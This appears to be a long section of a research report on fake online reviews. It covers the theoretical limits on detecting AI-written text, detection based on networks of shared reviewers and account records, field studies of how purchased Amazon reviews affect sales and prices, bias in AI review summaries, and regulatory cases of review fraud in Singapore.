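Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that the overlap between human and machine writing limits how well any detector can perform. They measure performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random machine text higher than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

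The total variation distance, TV, measures how far apart the two kinds of text are. For any set of possible texts, compare the chance that a machine writes something in the set with the chance that a person does. TV is the largest such gap. It is 0 if people and machines write identically and 1 if their texts never overlap. The limit is:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Because the texts a detector flags form a set, the share of machine texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV, and can never exceed 100%. Averaging this upper limit over every false-positive rate from 0 to 1 gives the formula.

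If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine texts is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At that distance, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine texts. Catching 90% at the same false-positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

Pangram's lowest AUROC on reviews in the 2025 audit was 0.998, which by the same formula implies a TV of at least 0.93. The machine reviews were therefore very different from the human ones. For example, the human Amazon reviews read at about a U.S. seventh-grade level, while the machine ones read at roughly a tenth- to fourteenth-grade level and used a more varied vocabulary.

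The limit matters only if machine text comes closer to human text. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it will as models improve, and their estimates of total variation distance did fall with larger GPT-2 models. But both audits found that later models have not become hard to detect by default. Epoch AI's imitation test supports the idea that detectors do worse when a model imitates how particular people write.

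Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a detector can judge many texts from one source together. In an invented example, a phrase appears in 55% of machine reviews and 45% of human ones. Checking a single review for the phrase gives an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than a coin toss. Counting the phrase across 25 reviews from one source gives about 0.76, and across 100 reviews about 0.92. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the TV for the combined texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of texts grows, and that the number needed rises with 1/TV², where TV is the value for a single text.

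The proof assumes that all the texts come from the same kind of writer, but a shop's page usually mixes honest and fake reviews. If a tenth are fake, the page differs from an honest one only a tenth as much as an entirely fake page would, and the detector needs about 100 times as many reviews. Grouping reviews by account avoids the mixture, but an account used for fraud may post only once, like most of the five-star raters at the business that Which? described. The platform then needs another way to work out which reviews belong together.

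### What tone control does to the authorship signal

Overall tone is a weak clue to whether a machine wrote a review. In an earlier collection cited in *DACTYL*, about 40% of the AI-written reviews and 30% of the human ones were positive. If that were the only difference, the total variation distance between the two groups would be 0.1, and no detector could exceed an AUROC of 0.595. Matching the human mix of tones would remove this clue but leave the differences in vocabulary and sentence structure. According to Epoch AI, GPTZero also relies on how predictable the word choices are, and a text can be predictable whether its praise is mild or strong.

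There is one authorship signal that tone control might damage. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *DSIPA*, start from the observation that models write with a steadier emotional tone than people do. Their method has a language model rewrite the text in a neutral tone and compares the sentiment of the original, σ(x), with that of the rewritten version, σ(x′):

divergence = log σ(x) − log σ(x′)

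Human text tends to change much more than machine text. An earlier paper, *Model-Agnostic Sentiment Distribution Stability Analysis for Robust LLM-Generated Texts Detection* (2025), uses the same difference. The 2026 paper reports improvements of up to 50% over other methods on F1, a score that combines the share of machine texts caught with the share of flags that are correct.

If a model is asked for a strongly emotional review, the result would presumably change more when rewritten neutrally, and so look more human. According to the paper, its method should withstand paraphrasing, style editing and translation, none of which sets a target tone. Its tests also cover news, code, essays, academic papers and community comments, most of which give the method more text to measure than a 33-word review.

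### What a flag is worth

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fake reviews and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 100 of 1,000 reviews are fake, it flags 90 fakes and 9 honest reviews, so 91% of its flags are correct. If only 30 are fake, it flags 27 fakes and about 10 honest reviews, and the share of correct flags drops to 74%. If only 10 are fake, more than half of the flagged reviews are honest, even though the detector's error rates haven't changed.

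The audited detectors do worse than this on short reviews. GPTZero caught about 92% of the short machine-written Amazon reviews and wrongly flagged 3% of the human-written ones. If 3% of a site's short reviews were machine-written, about half of the reviews GPTZero flagged would be human-written. For Pangram, the figure would be just under 40%.

These calculations measure how well a detector finds machine-written reviews, but a platform fighting fraud needs to find fake ones. On a site where 3% of reviews are fake, all of them machine-written, and 10% of honest customers ask a model to tidy their wording, a perfect detector of machine text would flag 30 fake reviews and 97 honest ones out of every 1,000. Only 24% of its flags would find fraud. The honest reviews it flagged might include one from a hotel guest who had a model translate her notes from Polish.

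Jabarian and Imas also point out that a detector's verdict doesn't reveal whether a model invented a text, rephrased a non-native speaker's draft or corrected its grammar. They suggest that an institution decide the highest false-positive rate it will accept, then set each detector's cutoff to stay within it. At a limit of 0.5% across all their texts, Pangram missed less than 0.4% of machine texts. GPTZero could meet the limit only by flagging nothing, because it wrongly flagged 0.7% of human texts at every cutoff they tried. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) examines the same problem in Arabic articles that people wrote and a model lightly polished.

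Sellers can also get around a good detector of machine-written text by paying people to write fake reviews. In the earlier worked example, nearly free machine-written text raised the share of fakes only from 30% to 33%, so even a perfect detector could only bring it back to 30%.

### Signs of fraud in the wording

Training software to detect fake reviews requires examples known to be fake, which are hard to find. Researchers have often used fake reviews that volunteers wrote for a study, or reviews that a platform had already filtered out. Software trained on a platform's removals mainly learns to repeat the platform's decisions.

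He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure*, identified sellers who bought fake reviews by observing them doing so. Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants randomly sampled about 1,500 Amazon products from Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers. For comparison, the researchers added 2,714 competing products that appeared near these in Amazon's search results. They trained software on 80% of the products and tested whether it could identify the fake-review buyers among the remaining 20%.

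Using only the 1,000 most distinctive words in each product's reviews, the software caught 56% of the fake-review buyers and wrongly flagged 7% of the comparison products. The wording was therefore useful for detection, but it came from human recruits writing before chatbots, and a broker who switches to a model changes the wording immediately. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* points out that published lists of fraud cues can also help people write better fakes.

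Extreme tone is a poor sign that a review is fake. On Trustpilot, 72% of reviews give five stars and 15% give one, so a filter that treated strong feeling as suspicious would flag most honest customers. It would also miss the moderately worded fakes that Knapp's model predicts, which large open models can already write.

A mismatch between a review's star rating and its wording is a more specific signal, but sellers can remove it with tone control, almost by definition, since they would mainly use tone control to generate text that suits the rating. Honest reviewers take less care to match the two. A customer who gives a lamp five stars and praises it without emotional words would get a neutral score from VADER, so a simple filter would flag her review but pass a machine-written rave.

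Repeated phrasing may hold up better as a sign of fraud, because a broker's hundred reviews of one lamp must all describe that lamp. Lerman and colleagues tested whether Trustpilot reviews became more alike around ten dates in 2023 and 2024 when OpenAI cut prices or released models. For each company with at least ten reviews in the week before or after, they converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close it was to the group's average. They expected AI-written reviews to be more alike but found no significant change. However, a few new AI-written reviews among many ordinary ones would barely change this measure, and Trustpilot had already removed the reviews its own software caught.

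### Reviewers in common

A seller who recruits in a Facebook group draws reviewers from a small pool. The groups that He and colleagues watched had about 16,000 members each, while 6.1 million people had reviewed products in Amazon's Home & Kitchen category. If two lamps each had 183 reviews from people picked at random from those 6.1 million, they would share about 0.005 reviewers on average. If each lamp instead got 50 of its reviews from the same group, they would share about 0.16, nearly 30 times as many. Both figures are too low because real reviewers vary in how active they are, but the gap explains why detection based on shared reviewers works.

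He and colleagues drew a network in which each product is a point and a line joins any two products with a reviewer in common. They then calculated four numbers for each product, including how many reviewers it shares and how close it is to other well-connected products. The most useful was the clustering coefficient:

clustering coefficient = lines among the product's neighbours / possible lines among them

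If a lamp shares reviewers with five other products, those five form ten possible pairs. If seven of the pairs also share reviewers, the coefficient is 0.7.

| Information used | Buyers caught | Comparison products flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-reviewer network | 80% | 16% | 0.890 |
| Two best network measures only | 79% | 17% | 0.879 |
| Ratings, timing, review counts and similar | 75% | 14% | 0.874 |
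| Words | 56% | 7% | 0.857 |
| Images | 34% | 21% | 0.592 |
| Everything | 83% | 12% | 0.932 |

The network alone does nearly as well as all the information combined, but its false-positive rate is high. If sellers bought fake reviews for 10% of products, only about 35% of the products it flagged would have them, or 44% with all the information. Sellers of some comparison products may have bought reviews elsewhere, which would make the true false-positive rate lower. He and colleagues still advise against banning sellers on this evidence, because bans would punish honest sellers and encourage others to buy fake reviews for competitors' products. They prefer making suspected products less visible.

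Tone has no effect on this signal because none of the network measures uses the text. A broker who wants to hide the pattern needs a larger pool of reviewers, which raises the account and recruitment costs in the formula, and cheaper writing doesn't reduce those costs.

Others had used such links before. *Spam Review Detection with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2019) describes Alibaba's network-based system against spam advertisements in its second-hand app Xianyu. *Review Trade* proposed finding groups of paid Amazon reviewers through the products they had reviewed in common. The 2022 study added a test of the network signal against sellers whom researchers had seen buying reviews.

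He and colleagues also tried the method without labels, on 65,000 Home & Kitchen products. Software sorted the products into 20 clusters, and two clusters with 3.4% of the products contained about 70% of the suspected buyers. Their own trained model had identified those suspected buyers using the same network measures, so this is weaker evidence than the first test.

### Later tests of networks, accounts and timing

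In the follow-up, *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (2026), Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues test whether outsiders can do this with public data alone. Their method found 92.2% of the reviewers whom they had separately observed being recruited. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews it found, 87 were for products that sellers had advertised in the Facebook groups. In Amazon's reviews from 2023, the method places nearly a fifth of five-star reviews, and about an eighth of those with a verified purchase, in what look like recruitment networks.

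The 92.2% is the share of recruits the method finds, and the 87 covers only the most blatant cases. Neither is a false-positive rate for ordinary reviewers. A bargain hunter who reviews everything she buys, for example, may share products with paid recruits and be flagged by mistake. With hundreds of millions of honest reviews, even a small false-positive rate would considerably inflate the one-in-five figure.

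Platforms have information that outsiders lack. *JARVIS* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer. The system starts from one review, finds the 25 most similar reviews from the previous 30 days, and adds the users, devices and internet addresses linked to them. Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, then reads this evidence and gives a verdict with reasons.

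Lu and colleagues collected 300,000 reviews and tested JARVIS on a portion of them. 98.8% of the reviews it flagged were deceptive, and it caught 90.1% of all the deceptive reviews. The same figures were 95.3% and 83.0% for JD.com's existing software, and 91.6% and 64.8% for a text classifier designed for machine-written restaurant reviews. They were 80.3% and 81.5% for the network method of He and colleagues, who built it to judge products, not single reviews. Removing the users, devices and addresses from JARVIS hurt its results more than removing the similar reviews did.

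Lu and colleagues don't explain how JD.com decided which reviews were deceptive. If investigators relied on device and address records, the test favours software that uses the same records. The live trial is better evidence because staff checked the flags. In that trial, the system caught 27% more fakes than the old system, its flags were 2.2% more accurate, and staff spent 75% less time checking.

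In the Nottingham test, general chat models did worse than people at judging reviews from the text alone. At JD.com, a mid-sized open model did well when given account records. The two tests used different reviews, but the contrast suggests that the evidence matters more than the model. Open weights make it cheap for platforms too to have a model read that evidence.

Language models can also run the accounts that post fake reviews. In *TH-GNN*, Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026) test a defence against fake profiles that AI agents use to push products in recommendation systems, which suggest items based on users' ratings. Their detector combines the text with the links between users and products and the intervals between reviews, since organised campaigns tend to post in bursts. It reached an average F1 of 0.870 over five kinds of attack. On the attacks by agents, it beat the best text-only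 detector by 10.9 points, and by 11.5 points when fake profiles were rarest. These attacks were simulated, and a real campaign could spread its reviews over months, though it would wait longer for the sales.

If better account and network detection raised removals from Amazon's 40% to 70%, each fake that stays up would cost twice as much, whether a person or a machine wrote it. In the earlier free-entry example, a rise from $14.60 to $29.20 cuts the share of fakes from 30% to about 7%. Those figures assume that a removed review has earned its buyer nothing. But shared reviewers become visible only after a campaign has posted a fair number of reviews, and by then many of the fakes will have earned their buyers something.

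## Field studies of what fake reviews do to sales, prices and buyers

A seller whose fake reviews stay up for weeks keeps the sales they brought in, even if the platform later deletes the reviews. To estimate those sales, researchers need to know which sellers bought reviews and when. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) takes this information from sellers' recruiting posts on Facebook. The same observation supplied the sellers known to have bought reviews for the network detector.

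### From a Facebook post to an Amazon listing

On an average day in 2020, He and colleagues found about 23 recruiting groups, and sellers posted some 570 requests a day in each. A seller would post a photo of the product and deal with interested members by private message. To avoid detection by Amazon, sellers sent no links and instead told recruits which words to search for and what the product looked like. Research assistants matched each post to a listing by running the same searches. The researchers dated each campaign from the first post they could find to the last. Campaigns averaged 23 days, but half lasted six days or less.

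Sellers accepted only recruits in the United States who had already reviewed other products, and encouraged them to write long, detailed reviews with photos. Most recruits got only a refund. For about 15% of the products, sellers added a commission, which averaged $6.24 and never exceeded $15.

The refund therefore covered everything the recruit did, including writing the review, so there was no separate writer's fee for a language model to save. The goods were the main expense. He et al. compare two products that both sell for $25, one costing $15 to make and the other $20. The seller needs 2.4 extra genuine sales to pay for one fake review of the first product, and 8.1 for the second. These figures fit an Amazon commission of about 8%, with tax and payment fees adding about 9% to the refund. At those rates, a fake review of the first product costs about $19, and each genuine sale earns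 $8. Products with a large markup are therefore the easiest to promote this way.

### What moved, and how fast it faded

A product's sales rank is its place on Amazon's best-seller list, so a lower number means more sales. The table shows how the recruiting products changed compared with the eight weeks before the first Facebook post, after allowing for differences between products and between calendar weeks.

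| Outcome | First two weeks | Next two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of new reviews | +0.11 stars | +0.03 stars (could be chance) |
| New reviews per week | +56% | +38% |
| Sales rank (lower is better) | -23% | -22% |
| Place in search results (lower is better) | -34% | -35% |
| Price | -1.3% | -1.6% |

The increase in ratings faded within weeks, but the higher search ranking lasted at least two months after recruiting stopped. Sales peaked in the last week of recruiting and then declined.

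The table can't show that the reviews caused the extra sales. Sellers tended to start recruiting reviewers after a period of falling sales, and they often cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time. The recruits also bought the products, and their purchases could explain much or even all of the increase. Estimated sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week, while new reviews rose from about six a week to nearly twice that.

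### The purge of March 2020

In mid-March 2020, Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual for a short time. Some sellers had the bad luck to start recruiting just before or during this purge, so they paid for reviews that largely failed to stay up. He and colleagues used 74 such products as a control group and compared them with 1,307 products whose sellers had started recruiting at other times. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other:

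effect = (after − before, other recruiting products) − (after − before, products hit by the purge)

The purge made it possible to compare the two groups of products. The number of reviews on the control products hardly rose, while the other products ended up with about 10% more reviews than the controls. Price, coupons and advertising did not differ significantly between the groups.

Fake reviews changed the logarithm of sales rank by -0.375, which means that the rank number was about 31% lower than it would have been without them. Allowing for the margin of error, the improvement was between 14% and 45%. He and colleagues describe the same effect as 45.5%, which is how much higher the rank number would have been without the fake reviews. Recruits presumably bought the control products too, so the comparison should remove most of their purchases from the estimate.

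The control group was small, with 74 products, and they were older and had about twice as many reviews as those in the treatment group. Matching similar products partly corrected for these differences. The purge also coincided with the start of the pandemic, when demand for some goods changed abruptly. Adjusting for the calendar week removes changes that affected every product equally, but not a surge in demand for one kind of product. Other definitions of the purge period gave similar results, from -0.325 to -0.377. The deletions were concentrated on particular reviewers rather than particular products, so Amazon probably didn't single out weak sellers.

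The estimate combines all the effects of a fake review, which adds five stars, raises the review count, helps the product in search results and gives shoppers something to read. It can't isolate the effect of the text, let alone its tone.

### What Amazon deleted

Amazon eventually deleted 43% of the reviews of products that the researchers saw recruiting fake reviewers, and 23% of the reviews of competing products that they did not see recruiting. The 43% includes honest reviews. If half of the recruiting products' reviews were fake and Amazon deleted their honest reviews at the 23% rate, it deleted about 63% of the fakes. The removal rate R in the cost formula may therefore be well above 40%, which would raise the cost of each surviving fake.

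Late removal does less damage to the seller than early removal. The median deleted review had been up for 53 days, and most campaigns were over within a month. The deleted reviews were longer than the ones that stayed, averaging 237 characters compared with 199, and had more photos. Their longer text did not protect them, which is consistent with a filter that relies mainly on account information.

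### Who buys fake reviews

In Dellarocas's model, either good or bad sellers could gain more from fakes, but the Amazon data suggest that bad sellers do. After sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, and average ratings ended up lower than when the campaign began. Among products that had been on sale for fewer than 60 days, more than a fifth of new ratings were one-star two months later. This is evidence against the idea that sellers of good new products use fakes to get established. Some of the one-star reviews may be angry attempts to correct an inflated average, but those also come from disappointed buyers.

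Before the campaigns, though, the products whose sellers recruited reviewers had a higher average rating than their competitors. Recruiting began in the first month on sale for only 94 of the roughly 1,500 products, and almost none belonged to a well-known brand.

In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) used Yelp's filter, which filtered out about 16% of restaurant reviews, as a stand-in for fraud, and checked their findings against businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting fakes. Restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones were more likely to have suspicious positive reviews, while chains, which depend less on Yelp, were less likely to. Restaurants that faced more competition received more suspicious negative reviews. Longer reviews were less likely to be filtered, the opposite of the pattern on Amazon. Language models can write long reviews as easily as short ones, so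 they would have been more useful against Yelp's filter of that time than against Amazon's.

Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared reviews of the same hotels on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, and Expedia, where only customers could. Independent hotels, which have more to gain from a good rating than chain hotels do, had more praise on TripAdvisor, and hotels near them had more complaints.

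Attacks like these are rare on Amazon because the attacker must buy the competitor's product at full price and gets none of the money back. On an open site, the purchase cost P is zero, so an attacker gets more for the money from a cheaply written complaint.

### Prices, honest sellers and mistrust

Gandhi and colleagues estimate how fake reviews affect everyone on Amazon, including honest sellers and people who never buy a boosted product, using a similar panel of about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited fake reviews. They call the effect of inflated ratings "misinformation" and the effect of shoppers' general doubt about ratings "mistrust."

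When fake reviews inflate a lamp's rating, its seller can charge more, and honest sellers cut their prices to keep customers. Shoppers who would have bought the lamp anyway are disappointed in it, but they lose money only through the higher price. Shoppers whom the fakes drew away from a better lamp lose the most, while those who still buy from an honest seller gain a little from the lower price. In the December 2024 draft, the median seller with fake reviews raised its price by $0.23, the median honest seller cut its price by $0.06, and shoppers lost about $0.24 on balance.

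The $0.23 is compatible with the price cuts that He and colleagues saw. Those cuts accompanied campaigns, while the $0.23 is the difference from prices in a simulated market without fake reviews. A seller can run a short promotion and still charge more than it could have with an honest rating.

In the 2025 version, sellers who buy fake reviews sell 27.2% more units on average and honest competitors sell 4.4% fewer, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*.

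These estimates depend on what shoppers believe, so Gandhi and colleagues ran a survey that paid participants for accurate answers. Shoppers had a reasonable idea of how common fakes were, as Knapp's model assumes of aware shoppers, but were poor at telling which products had them. They were especially suspicious of five-star ratings, although a high rating is a poor sign of manipulation, and largely ignored the number of reviews, even though a high number was one of the best signs of a credible rating. Participants thought they could recognise fakes by the wording, but reading the reviews didn't improve their accuracy. People had written those fakes, so the wording was already no help to shoppers before models could control tone.

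The researchers then built a model of demand in which shoppers respond to the quality they expect rather than to the star rating itself, so a lamp with the same rating sells less when shoppers suspect more fraud. They used the model to simulate hypothetical markets, such as one with fakes that nobody suspects, or one with no fakes where everyone is still suspicious. Misinformation accounts for most of the harm. In the 2024 draft, mistrust on its own left shoppers slightly better off because it increased price competition. In the August 2025 version, Gandhi and colleagues find that mistrust also leads to bad purchases, and that lower prices make up for most of the harm.

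The loss in the draft's model is $0.24, about 1% of the median purchase price. Akesson and colleagues found a far larger loss of 12% in their mock shop, where they compared shoppers who saw a heavily boosted product with shoppers who saw only honest reviews. The draft's model covers ordinary shopping, in which many people never consider a boosted product.

The $0.24 figure also assumes a fixed set of cheating sellers, so it can't be used to predict what happens if cheaper text brings in more of them.

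### What Amazon gains by acting

Amazon earns a commission on what its sellers sell, so fake reviews can raise its revenue by misleading buyers but lower it by making them mistrustful. In the 2024 draft, removing all fake reviews, along with the false beliefs and mistrust they caused, would slightly reduce Amazon's revenue. The 2025 version reaches the opposite conclusion, that fakes "ultimately harm the platform".

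The most likely explanation is that the two forces almost cancel out, so a modest revision to either estimate can change which is larger. The safer reading is that a complete clean-up would have little effect on Amazon's revenue.

In both versions, the most profitable policy in the model is to convince shoppers that enforcement is strict while blocking only enough fakes to be believed. If Amazon deletes fakes quietly, the inflated sales stop at once, but shoppers who haven't heard about it go on doubting honest ratings. UCLA Anderson Review reports that quiet deletion costs the platform the most in the short run and is Amazon's current policy.

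He and colleagues likewise did not see Amazon ban sellers or lower their products in search results, even after it had deleted many of their reviews. They suggest that lowering a product's search position when its reviews are deleted could turn fake reviews from profitable to very unprofitable. This would remove the longest-lasting benefit of fake reviews, and writing them better would not restore it.

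Fake reviews that cost little to generate change Amazon's incentives only if shoppers notice their effects. Amazon earns more commission from additional fakes that nobody suspects. If publicity about AI-written reviews makes shoppers distrust honest ratings as well, Amazon has a stronger reason to pay for enforcement and advertise it.

### How AI summaries pick up fakes

Since August 2023, Amazon has shown an AI-generated summary above the reviews. Its software picks out the themes that reviews mention most often, such as "brightness", marks each mention as positive or negative, and combines the marks. A small language model then turns the result into a paragraph. Reviews that mention none of the common themes don't affect the summary.

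Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, argue that this procedure favours fakes. A real customer may describe a particular experience, such as a cat knocking over a lamp, while paid reviewers tend to praise the same general merits. Zhai and Ching first tested this on archived Amazon reviews. They counted a five-star review as fake if earlier research had identified the product as one with purchased fake reviews and had also flagged the reviewer.

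The fake reviews averaged 61 words, compared with 45 for the other reviews. They were slightly more positive (4.66 versus 4.57 on a five-point scale) and more alike in meaning (0.203 versus 0.174 on a measure where 1 means identical). When the researchers used standard software to group reviews by theme, 50% of the fakes fell into a common theme, compared with 42% of the rest.

That gap is modest. If a fifth of a lamp's reviews were fake, fake reviews would make up about 23% of those used for the summary.

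Zhai and Ching then looked at the themes that Amazon itself displayed for 16,921 products in September 2025. They treated products sold by Amazon as unlikely to have fake reviews, and products with poor grades from RateBud, a website that rates the credibility of reviews, as likely to have them. About 74% of reviews contributed to the summary for the poorly graded products, compared with 40% for the rest. This comparison is partly circular because RateBud's grades partly depend on what the reviews say, so repetitive reviews could both lower a product's grade and cluster around a theme. The share was 45% for products not sold by Amazon and 33% for those it sold.

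The results by price support the argument. Fake reviews cost more on expensive products, so those products should have fewer of them, and the gap between Amazon's products and other sellers' should narrow. Among expensive products, the gap disappeared. After the summaries arrived, the sales ranks of Amazon-sold products also worsened by around 10% relative to others, while those of products likely to have fakes improved by around 20%. Other changes on Amazon over the same period could have contributed.

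Varying the style of fake reviews would get around a filter that looks for repeated phrases, but it would not reduce their weight in the summary, because the software groups reviews by theme. A hundred lamp reviews in different words, registers and degrees of warmth can all mention the good light, and all count towards that theme. To escape the grouping, a broker would have to give each review its own subject, and would then lose the extra influence. Machine-written reviews could even strengthen the bias if they run long, as they did in the Nottingham test, because a longer review has room for more themes.

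Fine control of tone does little for a seller when a summary counts positive and negative mentions of each feature. "Gorgeous light" and "bright enough to read by" both count as positive mentions of the light, so stronger praise doesn't improve the summary. A mild complaint makes a review believable, but a complaint about a stiff arm would count as a negative mention of the arm. Sellers therefore have a reason to order plain praise if they want a good summary, and to include small flaws if they want to persuade people who read single reviews.

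### When fakes backfire

Fake positive reviews may also hurt the business that buys them. *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (KRTV, 2026) reports a George Mason University study of the "Consumer Alert" banner that Yelp puts on the pages of businesses it suspects of manipulating reviews, typically for about 90 days. The study, by accounting professor Yi Cao (George Mason University, 2026), suggests that such businesses damage their reputation and lose consumers' trust.

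The banner exposes the business, so this is evidence about the cost of getting caught publicly. It belongs with the legal risk L in the cost formula, and we can learn little from it about fakes that nobody detects. Suppose, with invented figures, that a campaign raises a restaurant's sales by 25% for four weeks, which is worth one week's normal sales. If a banner then cuts sales by 20% for 13 weeks, it costs 2.6 weeks' sales. The campaign loses money only if the chance of a banner is above about 38%. The claim that fakes hurt more than they help is therefore true only where detection is likely enough.

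Gu, Cao and Fang (2026), in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, studied Apple's App Store and found that manipulated reviews raised an app's sales rank within a week of posting, even when they were negative. A developer who pays for fake negative reviews of a rival app may therefore be promoting it. The result also suggests that having more reviews increases sales to some extent, regardless of what the reviews say.

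### What tone adds to sales

No field study has measured how much more a review increases sales when its tone is well controlled. The recruits He and colleagues followed wrote their reviews in 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT, and Gandhi and colleagues rely on the same kind of human-written fakes. The products that Zhai and Ching examined in 2025 may well have machine-written reviews, but their measures don't distinguish these from human-written ones.

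Any estimate of how much tone control would add to sales is rough because it has to combine unlike studies. Fakes raised unit sales by 27.2% in the Amazon model. In the mock shop, the text accounted for about half of the combined effect of text and stars. In Knapp's model with 10% fakes, a well-aimed review is about a fifth more persuasive than a crude one to aware shoppers, and about 3% more persuasive to a half-naive public. If the recruits' reviews were all crude, perfect tone control would therefore raise the 27.2% by about three percentage points with aware shoppers and by less than half a point with the half-naive public. If the recruits already wrote competently, it would add almost nothing.

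A better estimate of how tone affects sales would need fake reviews that differ only in tone. Comparing existing fakes doesn't isolate tone, because recruits may write warmer reviews of better products, which sell more anyway. Platforms are in the best position to make such an estimate, because they hold the text, the accounts and the sales data. A sudden purge like the one in March 2020 would let them compare campaigns that were cut short by chance with similar ones that were not, separately for measured and gushing reviews.

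## Regulators' and platforms' records of prices and volume

Regulators' cases, reporting by journalists who approached suppliers, and platforms' annual reports give newer evidence than the field studies. The cases and the reporting are good evidence of how the trade works and what suppliers charge. The platforms' totals for fakes caught are very large but hard to interpret.

### A supplier with about 100 clients

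The Singapore operation exposed in September 2026 belonged to a company called Reputifly. According to The Business Times' *45 businesses, fake review provider taken to task over fabricated online reviews* (2026), it ran two websites, BuyReviewSG and GetReviewSG, and began selling fake reviews in or before 2023. The reviews appeared on Google, Facebook, Tripadvisor, Yelp, Trustpilot and the marketplace app Carousell.

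Reputifly's clients bought packages costing between S$139 and S$219 (roughly US$110 to US$170), AsiaOne reports. The reviews appeared at intervals, which avoids the sudden spike that the CMA lists as a warning sign. Clients also had a rating calculator, which presumably worked out how many five-star reviews they needed to reach a target average. AI wrote the reviews in varied styles, some beginning with reservations, and people recruited on Telegram posted them for a fee. If a platform removed reviews, Reputifly would replace up to 30% of them.

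Knapp's model predicts these reservations. They show that a commercial supplier thought restraint was worth offering. Nobody knows whether it worked, because nobody has compared the sales or removal rates of hesitant and gushing reviews. The reservations also didn't require fine control of tone, since any competent model can open a review with a complaint about parking when asked.

The price per review depends on how many reviews each package contained. A separate CNA investigation found fake reviews on sale for S$5 (about US$4) each. At that rate, S$139 would buy about 28 reviews and S$219 about 44. A clinic with 20 reviews averaging 4.0 needs 20 more five-star reviews to reach 4.5, so the smallest package would be enough. The lamp from the earlier example, with 183 reviews averaging 4.4, needs 37, which would cost S$185.

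If each of the 100 clients bought one package, Reputifly took in S$13,900 to S$21,900 and posted perhaps 2,800 to 4,400 reviews. If each bought one a month for three years, it posted 100,000 to 158,000. Trustpilot removed about 21,000 fake reviews a day in 2025, so the larger total equals about a week of its removals. The Reputifly case was the largest the regulator had investigated, by number of businesses involved.

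The regulator began with 47 of the clients, and 45 admitted buying fake reviews. They must remove the reviews and display apologies on their premises and online for six months. Two refused the regulator's terms and remain under investigation. Reputifly volunteered to donate its proceeds from the service to charity. A second phase covers the remaining clients and other businesses that may have bought fake reviews elsewhere.

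One supplier with many clients is also easier to trace than 100 separate fraudsters. If the same Telegram recruits posted for several clients, those clients share reviewers, a pattern that He and colleagues' network software detects.

### Firms that did the work themselves

The two earlier Singapore cases involved no supplier. Loft Home Furnishing, a furniture shop, posted fake five-star reviews on its own website between November 2022 and August 2023. Mothership's *Loft Home Furnishing caught putting fake 5-star reviews on website, gets warning* (2024) reports that the reviews carried customers' initials and photographs of the furniture in their homes. Because the shop owned the website, it needed no accounts or posters, and no outside platform could block the reviews.

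Lambency Detailing, the car-care business, posted its reviews on another company's site, Sgcarmart, but paid almost as little to do so. Sgcarmart gave businesses a QR code that let anyone submit a review without an account. According to CCCS, Lambency used this code to post reviews under its customers' names, with their registration numbers and photographs of their cars, and had ChatGPT write each one to match the service the customer had received. In a statement reported by The Business Times, the firm said employees had written the reviews "without proper disclosure".

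Lambency paid nothing extra for accounts, purchases or people to post the reviews. Its only other expense was the few minutes an employee would have spent writing each one, and the model removed most of that. Cheap text therefore cuts costs by the greatest proportion for a firm that fakes its own reviews on a site with weak checks.

Lambency used a hosted model, so OpenAI could in principle have refused the requests, but a request to write up a customer's paint treatment looks much the same whether or not the customer asked for it. An open-weight model has little advantage for a firm that needs a few dozen reviews.

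After a customer complained, the regulator's software detected Lambency's five-star reviews from mass postings on certain dates, not from their wording. Sgcarmart has since told the regulator that it is considering confirmation by text message or email, which would put a low price on the accounts used to post reviews.

### One-star ratings without a word

Some fraudsters don't need review text. The Star's *Small businesses face a new threat* (2025), a New York Times report, describes people who extort hundreds of dollars from small businesses by posting bad reviews on Google Maps or threatening to. In June 2025, a building contractor in Los Angeles received a WhatsApp message from a Pakistani number, and the sender claimed to have an order to post 20 reviews.

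A year later, similar messages reached Singapore. Mothership's *S'pore beauty chain hit by chain of dubious 1-star Google reviews* (2026) reports that a self-styled "Google review removal expert" wrote to Sommar Beauty Spa on 8 June. The chain didn't reply, and then received 13 or 14 suspicious reviews, mostly one-star ratings with no comment. Most of the accounts had never reviewed anything else, and the chain couldn't match the names to its customer records. After it filed a report, Google removed two of the reviews.

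Gain City, an electronics chain, had the same experience at five of its stores. Mothership's *Multiple Gain City outlets hit with fake 1-star reviews* (2026) reports that the person who approached one of the chain's showroom managers in April asked for payment only after a successful removal. One-star ratings without text became noticeably more frequent in June, though they were still a minority of the chain's recent reviews.

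Neither chain can prove that the person offering removal also posted the ratings, since someone selling removal might look for businesses with recent bad reviews. The case of Restaurant Ibid, also in Singapore, is clearer because its owner received an explicit demand in November 2025 for money to stop the reviews.

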